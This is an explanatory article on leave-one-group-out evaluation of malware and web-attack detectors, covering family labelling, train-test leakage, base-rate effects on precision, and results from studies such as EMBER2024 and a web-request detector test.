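# Leave-one-group-out evaluation of malware detectors, and how the choice of attack set changes measured robustness

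## Malware detectors, families and what a test score claims

Malware is harmful software such as viruses, worms, ransomware and spyware. A malware detector is a program that labels a file malicious or benign. Antivirus products have long relied mostly on signatures, patterns that an analyst writes to match one known piece of malware. For decades researchers have also trained statistical models on example files, hoping the models will catch malware that no signature matches.

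Malicious files mostly come in families, groups of files built from shared code. If the training data included files from the same families as the test files, a high score may only mean that the detector recognises those families. Leave-one-group-out evaluation addresses this by keeping each family in turn out of training and testing the detector on it. The same test works for network attacks and for malicious prompts to language models, where a family is a group of attacks made by one method.

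### From a file to a verdict

A model takes numbers as input, so a detector first converts the file into numerical features. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) divides most of these into static and dynamic features. Static features are extracted without running the file, and dynamic features by running it in a virtual machine and recording, for example, which system functions it calls. Dynamic features record behaviour directly, but some malware checks for a virtual machine and acts differently inside one. Static features take less work to extract, but packing, which wraps a program in a compressed or encrypted shell, can hide much of the content.

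*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset of 3.2 million files and a static detector that serves well as a worked example. Its code reduces each file to 2,568 numbers. They include the file's size, how random its bytes look, how often each byte value occurs, matches against 76 text patterns, fields from the file's headers, and warnings produced when the file does not parse properly. The model is LightGBM, a library that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. After 500 rounds, the trees' outputs are added to give a score.

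The labels come from VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on each file. Joyce and colleagues counted a file as malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and as benign if none did on a re-scan at least 30 days after it first appeared. They discarded all other files, which is common practice. Raff and Nicholas point out that the files on which antivirus products disagree are probably the hardest to classify, so dropping them inflates the measured accuracy.

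Other detectors don't use hand-designed features. The neural network MalConv takes a file's raw bytes in sequence, and some image models take the same bytes arranged in rows as a greyscale image.

Whatever its input, a detector outputs a score, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. The detector calls file x benign if its score f(x) is below the threshold t, and malicious otherwise. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) gives this rule for its Android detector. Lowering t catches more malware but also flags more harmless files. Developers should set t before they use the test data. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists tuning thresholds on the test set among the common sources of over-optimistic results.

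A family classifier, unlike a detector, takes a file already believed to be malicious and names the known family it belongs to. The one that comes with EMBER2024 chooses among 2,358 families and is right 67.97% of the time. Its recall, the share of a family's files that it names correctly, averages only 0.398 when every family counts equally, because it does much worse on the many small ones. A family classifier has no correct label for a file from a new family, which is why Raff and Nicholas want an extra class for "not in existing families". A detector can still correctly label such a file "malicious", so it makes sense to measure how often it does so for a family absent from its training data.

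### What a family is

*ClarAVy* (Joyce, Everett and colleagues, 2025) defines a malware family as a collection of malicious files that originate from the same source code. Members of a family resemble one another because malware writers usually modify existing code, adding a function or changing a setting, then recompile and release the result. The Conficker worm went through five major revisions this way. Polymorphic malware alters its own code each time it spreads but keeps the same behavior. Packing also changes a file's bytes, but two members of a family that went through the same packer often still look alike.

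Malware families are less clearly separated than the definition suggests. An expert can need ten hours or more to characterise one file, so large datasets take their family names from antivirus products. These products use different names for the same family, such as Andromeda, Gamarue and Wauchos. Malware authors also copy code from each other, which makes families even harder to tell apart.

Malware families differ enormously in size. The labelled malware in EMBER2024 falls into 6,787 families. Twelve have more than 10,000 files each and together make up 34% of all the malware in the training and test sets, while 3,124 have five files or fewer. A detection rate that weights every file equally therefore depends heavily on those twelve families.

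### Why a random split tests recognition

The simplest test randomly assigns, say, 80% of the files to a training set and 20% to a test set. If a family has ten files, a test file from it has no relative in the training set only when the other nine are also in the test set, and the chance of that is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Even for a family of three, the chance is only 4%. A random split therefore measures almost entirely how well a detector handles new files from families it was trained on.

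Some of those relatives are nearly identical files. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, audited ten datasets that present malware as images. In the eight where they could measure duplication, 14.6% to 50.6% of test images had an exact or near copy in the training set. The usual precaution of removing files with identical hashes (digital fingerprints of the whole file) does not help much, because two Android apps that differ only in a signing certificate and a version string have different hashes but identical code.

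Larson and Leach then retrained standard image models on splits where no test image had a near-copy in the training set. Accuracy fell by 3.7 to 10.5 percentage points on five of the seven datasets and did not measurably fall on the other two. In one of those two, Malimg, about a third of the test images originally had near-copies in the training set, so overlap does not always inflate the score.

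This evidence is limited because most of these models were family classifiers rather than detectors, and because the effect of near-duplicates depends on the file representation. The dataset *MOTIF* (2021) has 3,095 files with family labels from expert reports. When the files were represented as images, 19.7% were near-duplicates, and removing them lowered accuracy by 10.5 points. When the same files were represented as static feature vectors, 2.2% were near-duplicates, and removing them did not lower accuracy.

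*The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection* (Liu, Caragea and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence about detectors themselves. Liu and colleagues re-ran a published Android detector whose training data all predated its test data, but roughly 10% to 40% of the test apps in one dataset, and 10% to 30% in another, still had the same feature vector as a training app. In the second dataset, with 50 newly labelled apps a month, the detector missed 29.8% of the malware in the full test data and 55.7% after Liu and colleagues removed the matching apps, with almost the same false alarm rate. In a separate experiment of their own, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) beat a graph neural network on the full test data, but the neural network did better in seven of eight test periods after they removed the matching apps.

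Detectors in use do meet copies of old malware, which is an argument for including those copies in the test. Liu and colleagues accept that detectors meet them, but argue that a signature catches known malware with fewer resources, so a trained model's value depends on how well it detects the rest. This seems right if the test is meant to decide whether the model is worth having, but less so if it is meant to predict the hit rate of a whole product.

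Even after near-copies are removed, the training and test sets can still share malware families. Larson and Leach used TLSH, a fingerprint for which a lower distance means more similar bytes, to compare files in MOTIF. Pairs whose images were near-copies had median distances of 1 to 4. Other pairs from the same family had a median of 280, and pairs from different families had a median of 390. So files from the same family tend to be more similar than files from different families, even when they are not near-copies. Splitting files by date also leaves members of the same family in both the training and test sets. EMBER2024 trains on 52 weeks of files and tests on the next 12, but it removes near-copies only within each week, so the test set can contain variants of training files. *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* (Patel, Lu and colleagues, 2023) treats shared families as an information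 leak in itself, because an ideal detector would catch families that were not in its training data.

### The metrics, and why 1% is a lot

Testing a detector at a fixed threshold yields four counts: malicious files flagged, malicious files missed, benign files flagged, and benign files passed. The detection rate, or recall, is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign files that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall, and is high only if both are high.

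The EMBER2024 detector identifies 94.48% of malicious files at a false positive rate (FPR) of 1%. At these rates, it would detect about 9,448 of 10,000 malicious files and wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 benign files mixed in with them, so a larger share of its alerts would be false as the number of benign files grew.

| | 1 benign per malicious | 100 benign per malicious | 10,000 benign per malicious |
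|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files flagged | 9,448 | 9,448 | 9,448 |
| Malicious files missed | 552 | 552 | 552 |
| Benign files flagged | 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Benign files passed | 9,900 | 990,000 | 99,000,000 |
| Precision | 99.0% | 48.6% | 0.9% |
| F1 | 0.967 | 0.642 | 0.019 |

The detector, its detection rate D and its FPR are the same in every column. Only the mix of benign and malicious files changes. As the share of benign files grows, an alarm goes from almost certainly right to almost certainly wrong. With r benign files for each malicious one, precision is D/(D + r × FPR). At r = 10,000, this detector would need an FPR below about one in 10,600 for at least half of its alarms to be real.

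Stefan Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection in 2000, and people still overlook it, according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). The realistic column depends on the setting. *Machine Learning in Cyber-Security* (2018) describes ratios of 1 to 10,000 as common in security data. Raff and Nicholas cite a study of over 100 million machines that found 80 benign files for every malicious one among files that occurred only once. Researchers who take false alarms seriously usually aim for an FPR between 0.1% and 1%. Commercial antivirus products did far better in one outside test, with fewer than 20 false alarms in over a million files, although the make-up of that test is not public.

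Two further metrics do not require a fixed threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the FPR as t varies. The area under it, AUROC, equals the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. AUROC gives all FPRs equal weight, including rates that no user would tolerate. PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the mix of malicious and benign files.

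PR AUC and AUROC can differ widely on the same test. Joyce and colleagues report a PR AUC of 0.9971 for the EMBER2024 detector on its ordinary test set, which is half malicious and half benign. They give its AUROC as 0.9949 in one place and 0.9969 in another. They also assembled a challenge set of 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal had flagged at first. When these replaced the ordinary malware, AUROC was still 0.9542, but PR AUC fell to 0.5722. Part of the drop in PR AUC comes from the smaller share of malware in the test. The challenge files are tested alongside 303,000 benign ones, so a detector that scored files at random would get a PR AUC of about 0.02, compared with 0.5 on the balanced set. PR AUC values are therefore comparable only between tests with the same proportion of malware.

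### Two questions under the word "robustness"

None of these metrics specifies which malicious files go into the test, and "robustness" can mean different things. It can mean that the detector catches a family that was absent from its training data, or that it still catches a known sample after someone has altered it to evade detection without breaking what it does. Raff and Nicholas make a similar distinction when they ask researchers to measure accuracy on altered files as well as unseen ones, but an unseen file can still come from a family in the training data.

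Published work uses "robustness" in both senses. In *McNdroid* (2026), a benchmark of Android malware over 12 years, it means continuing to perform well as malware, the mix of malware families, and benign apps change. That is close to the unseen-family question but not identical, since each month brings new versions of old families as well as new families. The ELSA-RAMD benchmark, which Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues used to test their detector, has separate tracks for altered feature vectors, altered apps and change over time, and requires an FPR below 1% on benign data.

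Good performance on new malware families does not imply robustness to modified samples. For example, a detector may rely on a suspicious combination of permissions that many kinds of malware request. It may do well on a new family but still miss an old sample after the malware's author adds harmless-looking features to the app.

A robustness figure is therefore incomplete without its attack set, meaning the full list of families and evasion attacks used to test the detector and the limits placed on each. For tests on unseen families, this includes which families were kept out of training, how many files each one has, and where the labels came from. The source of the labels matters because the same family can have more than one name. Andromeda and Gamarue are the same family, so if a dataset lists them separately, holding out one leaves files from that family in the training set.

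In an evasion test, the attack set defines which alterations the attacker may make and the limits on them. In ELSA-RAMD's feature-vector track, an app is a string of up to 1,461,078 zeros and ones, each marking whether a permission, function call or network address is present. The attacker may flip at most k of them, knows which features the detector uses, and may query the detector without limit and read its scores. Each of these conditions affects the measured robustness. A flipped vector may not correspond to any working app, so the benchmark tests altered apps separately.

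Some attack sets contain only one attack. Larson and Leach trained an image-based detector on ordinary Android apps and tested it on versions processed by an obfuscator, a tool that rewrites code without changing its behaviour. Accuracy fell from 92.76% to 79.17%. This result is useful for judging the detector on one dataset's obfuscated apps, but it is a poor guide to how the detector would perform against an attacker who studies it and adapts, the kind of attacker that Arp and colleagues think most evaluations should assume. When a set contains several evasion attacks, evaluations often report worst-case robustness, the lowest detection rate across all of them. Adding an attack to the set can lower that figure but cannot raise it.

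## How a leave-one-group-out test is run

Leave-one-group-out evaluation, LOGO for short, has five steps.

1. Assign every malicious sample to one of G groups. Split the benign samples into three parts: one for training, one for setting the threshold and one for testing.
2. Take group g out of everything used to build the detector. Train a detector f_g on the benign training part and the malicious samples of the other groups.
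3. Choose a false-positive rate b, say 1%. Score the second benign part with f_g and set the threshold t_g so that a share b of those samples scores at or above it.
4. Count how many of the n_g samples in group g score at or above t_g. That share is the detection rate D_g. Score the third benign part as well, to see what FPR the threshold gives on fresh data.
5. Put group g back, take out the next group, and repeat until every group has had its turn.

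Each round of the test is one fold and produces a different model. A score of 0.7 from one model may not mean the same as 0.7 from another, so the threshold varies between folds to keep the false positive rate (FPR) the same. For the same reason, AUROC is only meaningful within a fold, not over scores pooled from several folds.

### Pooled and family-averaged scores

The folds give G detection rates, and there are two common ways to turn them into one number:

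family-averaged score = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_G) / G

pooled score = (n₁D₁ + n₂D₂ + … + n_G D_G) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_G)

Suppose three families have 900, 80 and 20 files, and the detector catches 99%, 50% and 10% of them when each family is held out. It flags 891 + 40 + 2 = 933 of the 1,000 files, so the pooled score is 93.3%. The family average is (99 + 50 + 10) / 3 = 53%. The two scores can also move in opposite directions. If a new version catches all of the largest family and none of the smallest, with no change on the middle one, the pooled score rises to 94% and the family average falls to 50%.

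The pooled score estimates the chance of catching a file drawn at random from the dataset, and the family average estimates the expected detection rate on a family drawn at random. A held-out family stands in for one that nobody has seen yet, and the size of an old family is little help in predicting how common the next one will be, so the family average seems the better summary for this purpose. Weighting by size is reasonable for groups that already exist. Williams, Sobey and Karafili (2026), who trace malware to the hacking group behind it in *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience*, prefer it because a group that is rare in their data is probably rare in practice.

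This average is also the noisier one. Detecting 2 of 20 files gives a rate of 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 30%, and that rate has a one-third weight in the average. Raff and Nicholas raise a similar concern about giving every family equal weight when some are very rare.

*Family Ties*, by Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues, describes a dataset called Malicia that shows both problems. One of its 53 families has 5,820 of the 9,908 files, or 58.7%, so a detector that missed this family entirely could not get a pooled score above 41.3%. Another 23 families have a single file each. These families would make up 43% of the family average, and each could only score 0% or 100%. Setting a minimum family size reduces the noise, but it also changes which families the test covers.

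### Assigning samples to families

Step 1 depends on knowing which family each file belongs to. These labels mostly come from tools that combine the names given by many antivirus products, and the tools are often wrong. When Joyce and colleagues tested their own tool, ClarAVy, against labels from outside the antivirus industry, it named the right family for 64% of the files in one dataset and 57% in another. AVClass, the usual choice, was right for 51% and 44% with its default settings. For 18.64% of the files in the first dataset, no antivirus product gave the true name, so no way of combining the names could have recovered it. *AndroTruth* (2025) points out that when several products share a mistake, a labelling tool may pass it on.

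A wrong label can put files from the same family in both the training and test sets. If a file from family A is labeled B, it stays in training when the researchers hold out A. When they hold out B, the file is tested as unseen even though its real relatives are in the training set. Both errors tend to raise the measured detection rate. Malicious files with no family label may also belong to the held-out family, so the safe choice is to leave them out of training.

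Aliases, which are different names for the same family, such as Andromeda and Gamarue, cause the same problem on a larger scale. The accuracies above don't reflect it, because Joyce and colleagues counted a label as correct if it was any known alias of the true family. A tool could split a family between two names and still score 100%.

ClarAVy treats two names with unrelated spellings as one family if each appears in more than 1,000 scan reports and more than 95% of the reports with either name also contain the other. AVClass requires this overlap in only one direction, so it more easily merges names that don't belong together. At least 46% of the 4,117 new alias pairs AVClass found in about 40 million reports were wrong. Under ClarAVy's stricter rule, however, aliases that appear in fewer than 1,000 reports stay separate unless their spellings are similar or a prepared list links them.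 This mostly affects small families, which have the most influence on a family average.

Researchers can keep only the labels a tool is confident about. ClarAVy's labels with a confidence of at least 70% were about 90% accurate on the first dataset, though Joyce and colleagues warn that the files that pass such a filter are probably less evasive. *Residual Community Prototypes Under-Reject Held-Out Malware Families in FCG-MFD* (2026) uses a dataset that represents each program as a graph of which functions call which. Before splitting the data, the researchers took another precaution by discarding graphs whose structural fingerprint appeared under more than one family label.

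Even with perfect labels, the evaluator must decide where one family ends and another begins. ClarAVy wrongly labelled 168 files as the Zeus family, and 133 of them came from Citadel, Gameover Zeus and other programs built on Zeus's source code. If a family is defined as files from the same source code, ClarAVy was arguably right about those 133. *MOTIF* keeps a rebranded program in its original family, but starts a new family when a program has significant new functions and a new name in later reports. Under this rule, holding out Citadel leaves Zeus in the training set, so the test measures how well the detector handles a new offshoot of a family it has seen. Holding out Zeus and all its offshoots is a harder test.

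Grouping files by similarity instead of by name avoids the naming problem but creates others. Vitale and colleagues clustered 79,993 malicious Windows files using 11 features that are quick to compute. Features based on code-signing certificates almost never put two families in one cluster, but they grouped few files together. Fingerprints of the whole file or its structure had a precision of 94% to 97%, and up to 45% of the mixed clusters from whole-file fingerprints could be due to packers, installers and similar tools that make unrelated programs look alike. Analysts who cluster malware care most about not mixing families, but in a hold-out test it is worse to split a family over two clusters, because one can be held out while the other stays in the training data. A mixed cluster only removes more files from training than necessary.

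### Benign samples, features and thresholds

The benign files matter as much as the malicious ones, and they usually have no families to hold out. The three benign parts should not share files or, if possible, near-copies. The source of the benign files can also decide the result. Raff and Nicholas describe detectors trained on benign files from a Windows installation, which learn to classify anything not made by Microsoft as malicious. Holding out one family does not remove a shortcut like this, which works on every family because none comes from Microsoft. Such a detector would do extremely well in a LOGO test but would be useless on a computer with other companies' software.

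The second benign part also has to be large enough for the chosen FPR. With 10,000 benign samples, the ten highest scores determine the threshold for a 0.1% FPR.

Everything fitted to data before training must also exclude the held-out family. This rule covers feature selection, scaling (dividing each feature by its spread in the data), the removal of rare features, and the choice of settings such as the number of training rounds. Feature selection is easy to overlook because researchers often do it once at the start. *VOLTRON* (2025) tests a detector that represents programs by the system functions they call, on five folds in which no family appears in both training and test. However, its list of functions came from the training set of an earlier experiment with a different split, so families held out in the new folds may have influenced which functions the detector uses. It is hard to tell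 how much this matters without repeating the experiment with a new list for each fold.

Some models must be retrained when a family is left out, even if that family has its own label or component that can be removed. Williams and colleagues had one set of classifiers per hacking group and still had to retrain all of them, because the other groups' classifiers had learned from the excluded group's files as negative examples.

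Some published tests deliberately train the detector on samples from the held-out family. *HYDRA* (2026), a study of Android malware, leaves one family out of the initial training in each fold, then uses half of that family's samples to adapt the detector and the other half to test it. This measures how well a detector learns a new family once some samples are available, but not whether it would have caught the first ones.

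Evaluators can set thresholds on benign samples alone, as in step 3, or on malicious samples as well, for example so that the detector misses at most 5% of the attacks in a calibration set. A limit on missed attacks set this way applies only to known families, and the detector can miss a much larger share of attacks from a new one.

### A test on seven families of web attacks

In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) ran a LOGO test and made most of these choices explicitly. They studied a fast model that reads every request sent to a website, closes most as benign and escalates the rest to a slower model or a person. An attack that the fast model closes is never examined again. The detection rate is therefore the share of attacks escalated, and the FPR is the share of benign requests escalated, which they fixed at 5% for their main results.

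The benign data were requests recorded while people browsed 692 real websites. The attacks were strings from a public collection, grouped by method into seven families. The three largest were cross-site scripting (planting code in a page that other users load), path traversal (using sequences such as "../" to reach files outside the website's folder) and command execution. The other four were SQL injection, Log4Shell, XML external entities and Shellshock.

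The original test tool sent every attack string inside the same kind of request. A classifier given only the outline of each request, without its values, separated attacks from benign traffic with an AUROC of 1.000. LOGO can't remove this kind of shortcut, so Kisielewicz and colleagues put each attack string into a field of a real request instead. The same classifier's AUROC fell to 0.496, no better than guessing.

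They then held out each family in turn from training, threshold setting, and recalibration, which converts a model's scores into probabilities. In each fold, they fine-tuned two small models, ModernBERT (a language model) and Laya, and trained an n-gram model, which counts short runs of characters. Path traversal was the hardest family for these detectors. Since traversal was a known family in the other folds, they could compare detection of the same requests with and without traversal in training.

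| | Traversal known | Traversal held out | Family-averaged, each held out | Pooled, each held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 99.8% | 55.4% | 90% | 81% |
| Laya, fine-tuned | 99.3% | 31.1% | 88% | 71% |
| n-gram model | 97.3% | 2.1% | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published rates and sizes of the seven families. Here the pooled score is lower than the family average because the worst family is also the largest. In the example with three families, it was higher. Traversal makes up 38% of the held-out attacks only because the researchers capped it and cross-site scripting at 3,000 strings each. A different cap would change the pooled scores but barely affect the family averages.

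Comparing the same requests is a strength of the design. The first column shows that a low detection rate on a held-out family isn't simply due to the family being hard to detect. The comparison may still overstate the loss somewhat. As Kisielewicz and colleagues acknowledge, differently encoded versions of one attack string can appear in both the training and test sets when traversal is known, which inflates the detection rates in the first column.

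The n-gram model's results on other families also depended on an incidental encoding detail. The test tool writes an opening parenthesis as "%28", which appears in 0.2% of benign requests but in at least 67% of the attacks in four of the families, and in no traversal attack. After the researchers decoded all requests and retrained the model, its detection of held-out cross-site scripting fell from 88% to 15%. ModernBERT's results barely changed. A good LOGO score can thus come from a pattern that the families share in one dataset but that a new attack need not contain.

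Kisielewicz and colleagues trained ModernBERT ten times without traversal, on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed or nothing at all. Detection of held-out traversal ranged from 50% to 81%, while detection of the known families never fell below 98.4%. A developer could not have used the ordinary test results to decide which of the ten models to choose, and a LOGO test with one run per fold could have produced any result between 50% and 81%.

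The choice of FPR mattered just as much. The model that caught 81% of held-out traversal attacks at an FPR of 5% caught 6% at 0.1%. Thresholds set partly on known attacks did no better. A rule designed to close at most 5% of attacks closed 65% of held-out traversal attacks when applied to ModernBERT's scores. ModernBERT's probabilities were also misleading, since it gave 37% to 60% of these attacks, depending on the run, less than a 5% chance of being an attack.

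The test covered only seven attack families, and only three of them had more than 1,000 held-out attacks. Over its three main runs, ModernBERT caught an average of 98% of held-out cross-site scripting attacks and 56% of held-out traversal attacks, so its detection rate for an eighth family is hard to predict.

### Detectors pretrained on unknown data

The same study tested Jev and Clef, two commercial models that answer questions about a text by giving a probability. Kisielewicz and colleagues used them without any training on web attacks. Both caught at least 97.6% of every held-out family at a false positive rate of 5%, which looks far better than ModernBERT's results.

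But for these models, leaving out a family doesn't change any decisions, because the model f is the same in every fold and the threshold depends only on benign scores. The LOGO result is therefore the ordinary detection rate for each family. Whether a family is new to the model depends on its pretraining data, which the companies have not fully disclosed. These attack strings have been public for years, so that data may include them. The figures are good evidence that an operator can use Jev and Clef without collecting examples of each attack, but weak evidence about how well they detect attacks that no one has seen before.

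For a fine-tuned model, LOGO removes a family from the fine-tuning data but not from the pretraining data. ModernBERT was pretrained on a large body of text, so it may have seen traversal attacks before fine-tuning. Its failure on traversal is more striking because any such exposure should have helped.

One way around the problem is to test on attacks published after the model's release. Jev caught all nine such exploits, and Clef caught four of five. Nine out of nine is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 66%, and the nine exploits belong to known types of attack. Kisielewicz and colleagues also built "benign twins" for 62 recent exploits by replacing the attack in each request with a harmless value. Jev flagged 37% of the twins, although its threshold was set to flag 5% of benign traffic. It was therefore partly reacting to the unusual shape of the requests.

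Another way to hold out an attack is to use a version of the detector from before the attack was known. Log4Shell became public in December 2021, and the researchers tested a widely used set of hand-written rules from June of that year. With standard settings, the rules blocked every Log4Shell string placed in an ordinary field, because a rule for a different attack happened to match. They blocked only 2% of the strings placed in a request's headers, which that rule doesn't check. This is as clean as a hold-out can be, but it requires a dated version of the detector and an attack that appeared afterwards. The researchers tried the same with a language model from before Log4Shell but gave up, because it ranked even attacks that predate Log4Shell below benign requests.

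### Other ways to split the data

LOGO needs one training run per family, or several per family if the results vary between runs. With the 6,787 families of EMBER2024, this is hardly feasible. A family-disjoint split, which puts some families in the training set and the rest in the test set, takes less compute. It can be done once, or over a few folds as in *VOLTRON*. Each split removes many families from training at once, so the training data is less varied and less likely to include a close relative of a test family. The result also depends on which families are in the test set.

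Leave-one-dataset-out holds out a whole dataset, often with its own benign samples and collection method. It tests whether a detector works on data that somebody else gathered, but the training and test data may well share families. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) trains an image-based model on one Windows dataset and tests it on another, and notes that families such as Allaple and Yuner in the second appear under different labels in the first. It runs a separate test on families that are absent from training. Comparing family names isn't enough to find such overlaps. Vitale and colleagues found eight files that were in two of their datasets, and three of them had different family names in each.

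| Split | Missing from training | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-family-out | One family | Would the detector catch a new family, given all the others? |
| Family-disjoint split | Many families at once | How far does knowledge of some families carry over to the rest? |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | One source of data | Does the detector work on data collected elsewhere? |
| Split by time | Everything after a date | How well will today's detector do in the coming months? |

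A split by time comes closest to how people use a detector, and it can lower scores a lot. Raff and Nicholas cite a 2015 experiment by Saxe and Berlin that trained a detector on files compiled before the end of July 2014 and tested it on later ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, detection fell from 95.2% to 67.7%. Compile dates are easy to forge, so the split was imperfect. Pendlebury (2021), in *Machine Learning for Security in Hostile Environments*, argues that experimental bias had inflated the results of earlier leading detectors. His time-aware tests train a detector on one period, such as a year, test it on each following month, and combine the monthly scores into a single figure called Area Under Time.

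Such a drop is weak evidence of how a detector handles new families, because most malware in a later period comes from old ones. *PhantomCall* (2026) checked this for a detector trained on files from 2024 and tested on files from 2025. Of the families in the test, 72% to 74% were already in the training data, and they accounted for 95% to 97% of the labelled test files. The true overlap may be lower, since 14% of the test files had no family label and many of those plausibly belong to new families. Even so, a split by time mainly measures how well a detector keeps up with new versions of familiar malware and with changes in benign software.

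LOGO has the opposite weakness because it ignores dates. A detector tested on a held-out family from 2015 may have trained on malware from 2020, including programs whose authors copied code from that family. A stricter test would train on files up to a date, then test only on later files from families with no earlier members. With an overlap like the one in *PhantomCall*, that would leave 3% to 5% of the labelled test files, so researchers would need a very large collection to measure detection for each family.

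## How well malware detectors do on families they have never seen

EMBER2024 is large enough for the stricter test, in which a detector trains on files up to a certain date and is tested on families that first appear later. Joyce and colleagues found 75 families, with 2,709 files in total, that each had at least ten files in the 12 test weeks and none in the 52 training weeks. On those files plus the 303,000 benign files from the full test set, the detector had a PR AUC of 0.8992, compared with 0.9971 on the full test set.

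Joyce and colleagues conclude that performance clearly degrades on new families. It probably does, but we can't tell by how much from the two PR AUC scores. They aren't directly comparable because half of the full test set is malicious, compared with only 0.9% of the new-family set.

PR AUC is the average precision over all levels of recall. The new-family set has 112 benign files for each malicious one, so an FPR of 1% produces 1.12 false alarms per malicious file. This limits precision at that threshold, or any lower one, to 1/(1 + 1.12), or 47%. If the ordinary test malware were reduced to 2,709 files, to give the same ratio, the detector would still catch 94.48% of it at an FPR of 1%, but its PR AUC could be at most 0.9448 × 1 + 0.0552 × 0.47 = 0.97. At least a quarter of the gap between the two published scores therefore comes from the ratio of benign to malicious files.

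The same reasoning gives a lower limit on the detection rate for the new families. If the detector catches a share D of their files at an FPR of 1%, PR AUC is at most D + 0.47(1 − D), so a score of 0.8992 requires D to be at least 81%. The true figure could be anywhere from 81% to 100%, so detection may have fallen well below 94.48% or not fallen at all. Reporting the detection rate at a fixed FPR would have resolved this uncertainty.

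About 16% of the malicious files in EMBER2024 have no family label, and the detector trained on unlabelled files too, so it may already have seen some of the 75 families. The new families' files make up only 0.9% of the test malware, so a detector that missed every one would lose less than a percentage point from its headline score.

### Files that antivirus products missed

The EMBER2024 challenge set tests detectors on malware that antivirus products missed at first, rather than on unseen families specifically. Joyce and colleagues collected its files over all 64 weeks, including the training period, so many may belong to families that the detector had trained on.

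The detector's PR AUC was 0.5722 on the challenge set, far below its 0.8992 on new families. Malware makes up 2% of the challenge test and 0.9% of the new-family test, a difference that should have raised the challenge score. For this detector, files that had evaded antivirus products were harder than files from new families.

The challenge set also shows that the choice of metric can change which detector looks better. Joyce and colleagues tested two detectors on its 256 Android apps, one trained on all file formats and the other only on Android apps. The Android detector had the higher AUROC (0.9101 against 0.8700), but the general detector had the higher PR AUC (0.7644 against 0.2374). With so few malicious files among 24,000 benign ones, PR AUC depends mostly on the files with the highest scores, while AUROC depends on the whole ranking.

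### Static and dynamic features on 1,500 small families

An earlier test gives more detail on which features carry over to new families. In *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023) trained random forests on equal numbers of files from each of 670 malware families and on 16,611 benign files from a public software repository. They then tested the detectors on 18,000 files from 1,500 other families, each of which had fewer than 100 files in their collection.

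| Features | Known families | Unseen families | Unseen families, skewed training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 95.7% | 81.5% | 65.3% |
| Dynamic | 89.2% | 89.8% | 85.5% |
| Both | 93.4% | 90.8% | 63.7% |

The first column gives detection rates. For unseen families, Dambra and colleagues report accuracy, which equals the detection rate because, by their description, that set contains only malware. On known families, accuracy also counts benign files and was 95.7%, 92.9% and 94.8%. The dynamic detector's detection rate did not fall on unseen families, although comparing the accuracy figures would suggest a loss of three points.

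The static detector lost 14 points. By a standard measure of feature importance, about half of its decisions rested on short byte sequences. Dambra and colleagues note that these can work like signatures, and a new family may contain none of them. Dynamic features include actions that many kinds of malware have to take. Changes to the Windows registry, a database of system settings, were the second most important group of features for separating malware from benign files but helped little in telling families apart. Dambra and colleagues think this is because many families change the same settings, for example to run when Windows starts or to turn off its protection.

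On another test set, made up of files that antivirus products had given only generic names, the static detector did better than the dynamic one, classifying 94.3% of the files correctly against 80.5%. Some of these files may well belong to known families, so this doesn't contradict the first result, but it is a reason not to conclude that dynamic features are always the safer choice for unfamiliar malware.

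Dynamic features gave an average detection rate of zero on at least ten of the families in the training set. If someone held out one of these families, the detector would presumably still score zero, but the family's absence from training would not be the cause. A held-out score therefore needs to be compared with the score on the same family when it is included in training.

The last column of the table comes from a training set in which family sizes were as uneven as in *MOTIF*, with five files or fewer for 70% of families. The static detector caught 96.0% of malware on an ordinary test with the same skew, but only 65.3% on unseen families. Dambra and colleagues conclude that detectors generalise better when all families have the same number of training files. That may be true, but the skewed set also had only 4,821 malicious files, less than a third as many as the balanced set, and the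 same number of benign files. Having less malware in training could by itself make a detector call more files benign.

At least 20 antivirus products had flagged each file from the unseen families, so these results cover new families that are fairly easy to recognise as malware. Detectors would probably do worse on evasive ones.

### New kinds of Android malware

MalNet-Tiny is a set of Android apps, each represented as a graph of which functions call which. It has five classes of equal size, four of malware and one of benign apps. In *Quantifying the Generalization Gap*, Tran, Said and colleagues (2025) built two variants of it to test classifiers on unfamiliar apps. They use "family" for a broad category such as adware and "type" for a name such as Airpush, which other researchers would call the family.

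The first variant, MalNet-Tiny-Common, has the same categories as the original set but different names within them. For example, the adware is Airpush in the original set and StartApp in the new one. Tran and colleagues describe such apps as new variants of known families, but if a family is defined by shared code, the apps are closer to new families in known categories.

Four graph neural networks trained on the original set scored between 47.4% and 48.4% on MalNet-Tiny-Common. The one that did best on ordinary test data fell from 93.5% to 48.2%. These scores measure how often a network chooses the right category, so the 45-point drop isn't a drop in detection. A network that mistakes StartApp for a downloader is marked wrong, although a detector that called it malicious would be right. If the network that scored 48.2% classified every benign app correctly, it put 35% of the malware in the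 right category and might still have recognised most of the rest as malware.

The features again made a large difference. The original graphs contain only the pattern of calls between functions. When Tran and colleagues added information such as function names and a language model's numerical summary of the code, one network's score rose from 47.4% to 61.6% on MalNet-Tiny-Common, but by only about four points on ordinary test data.

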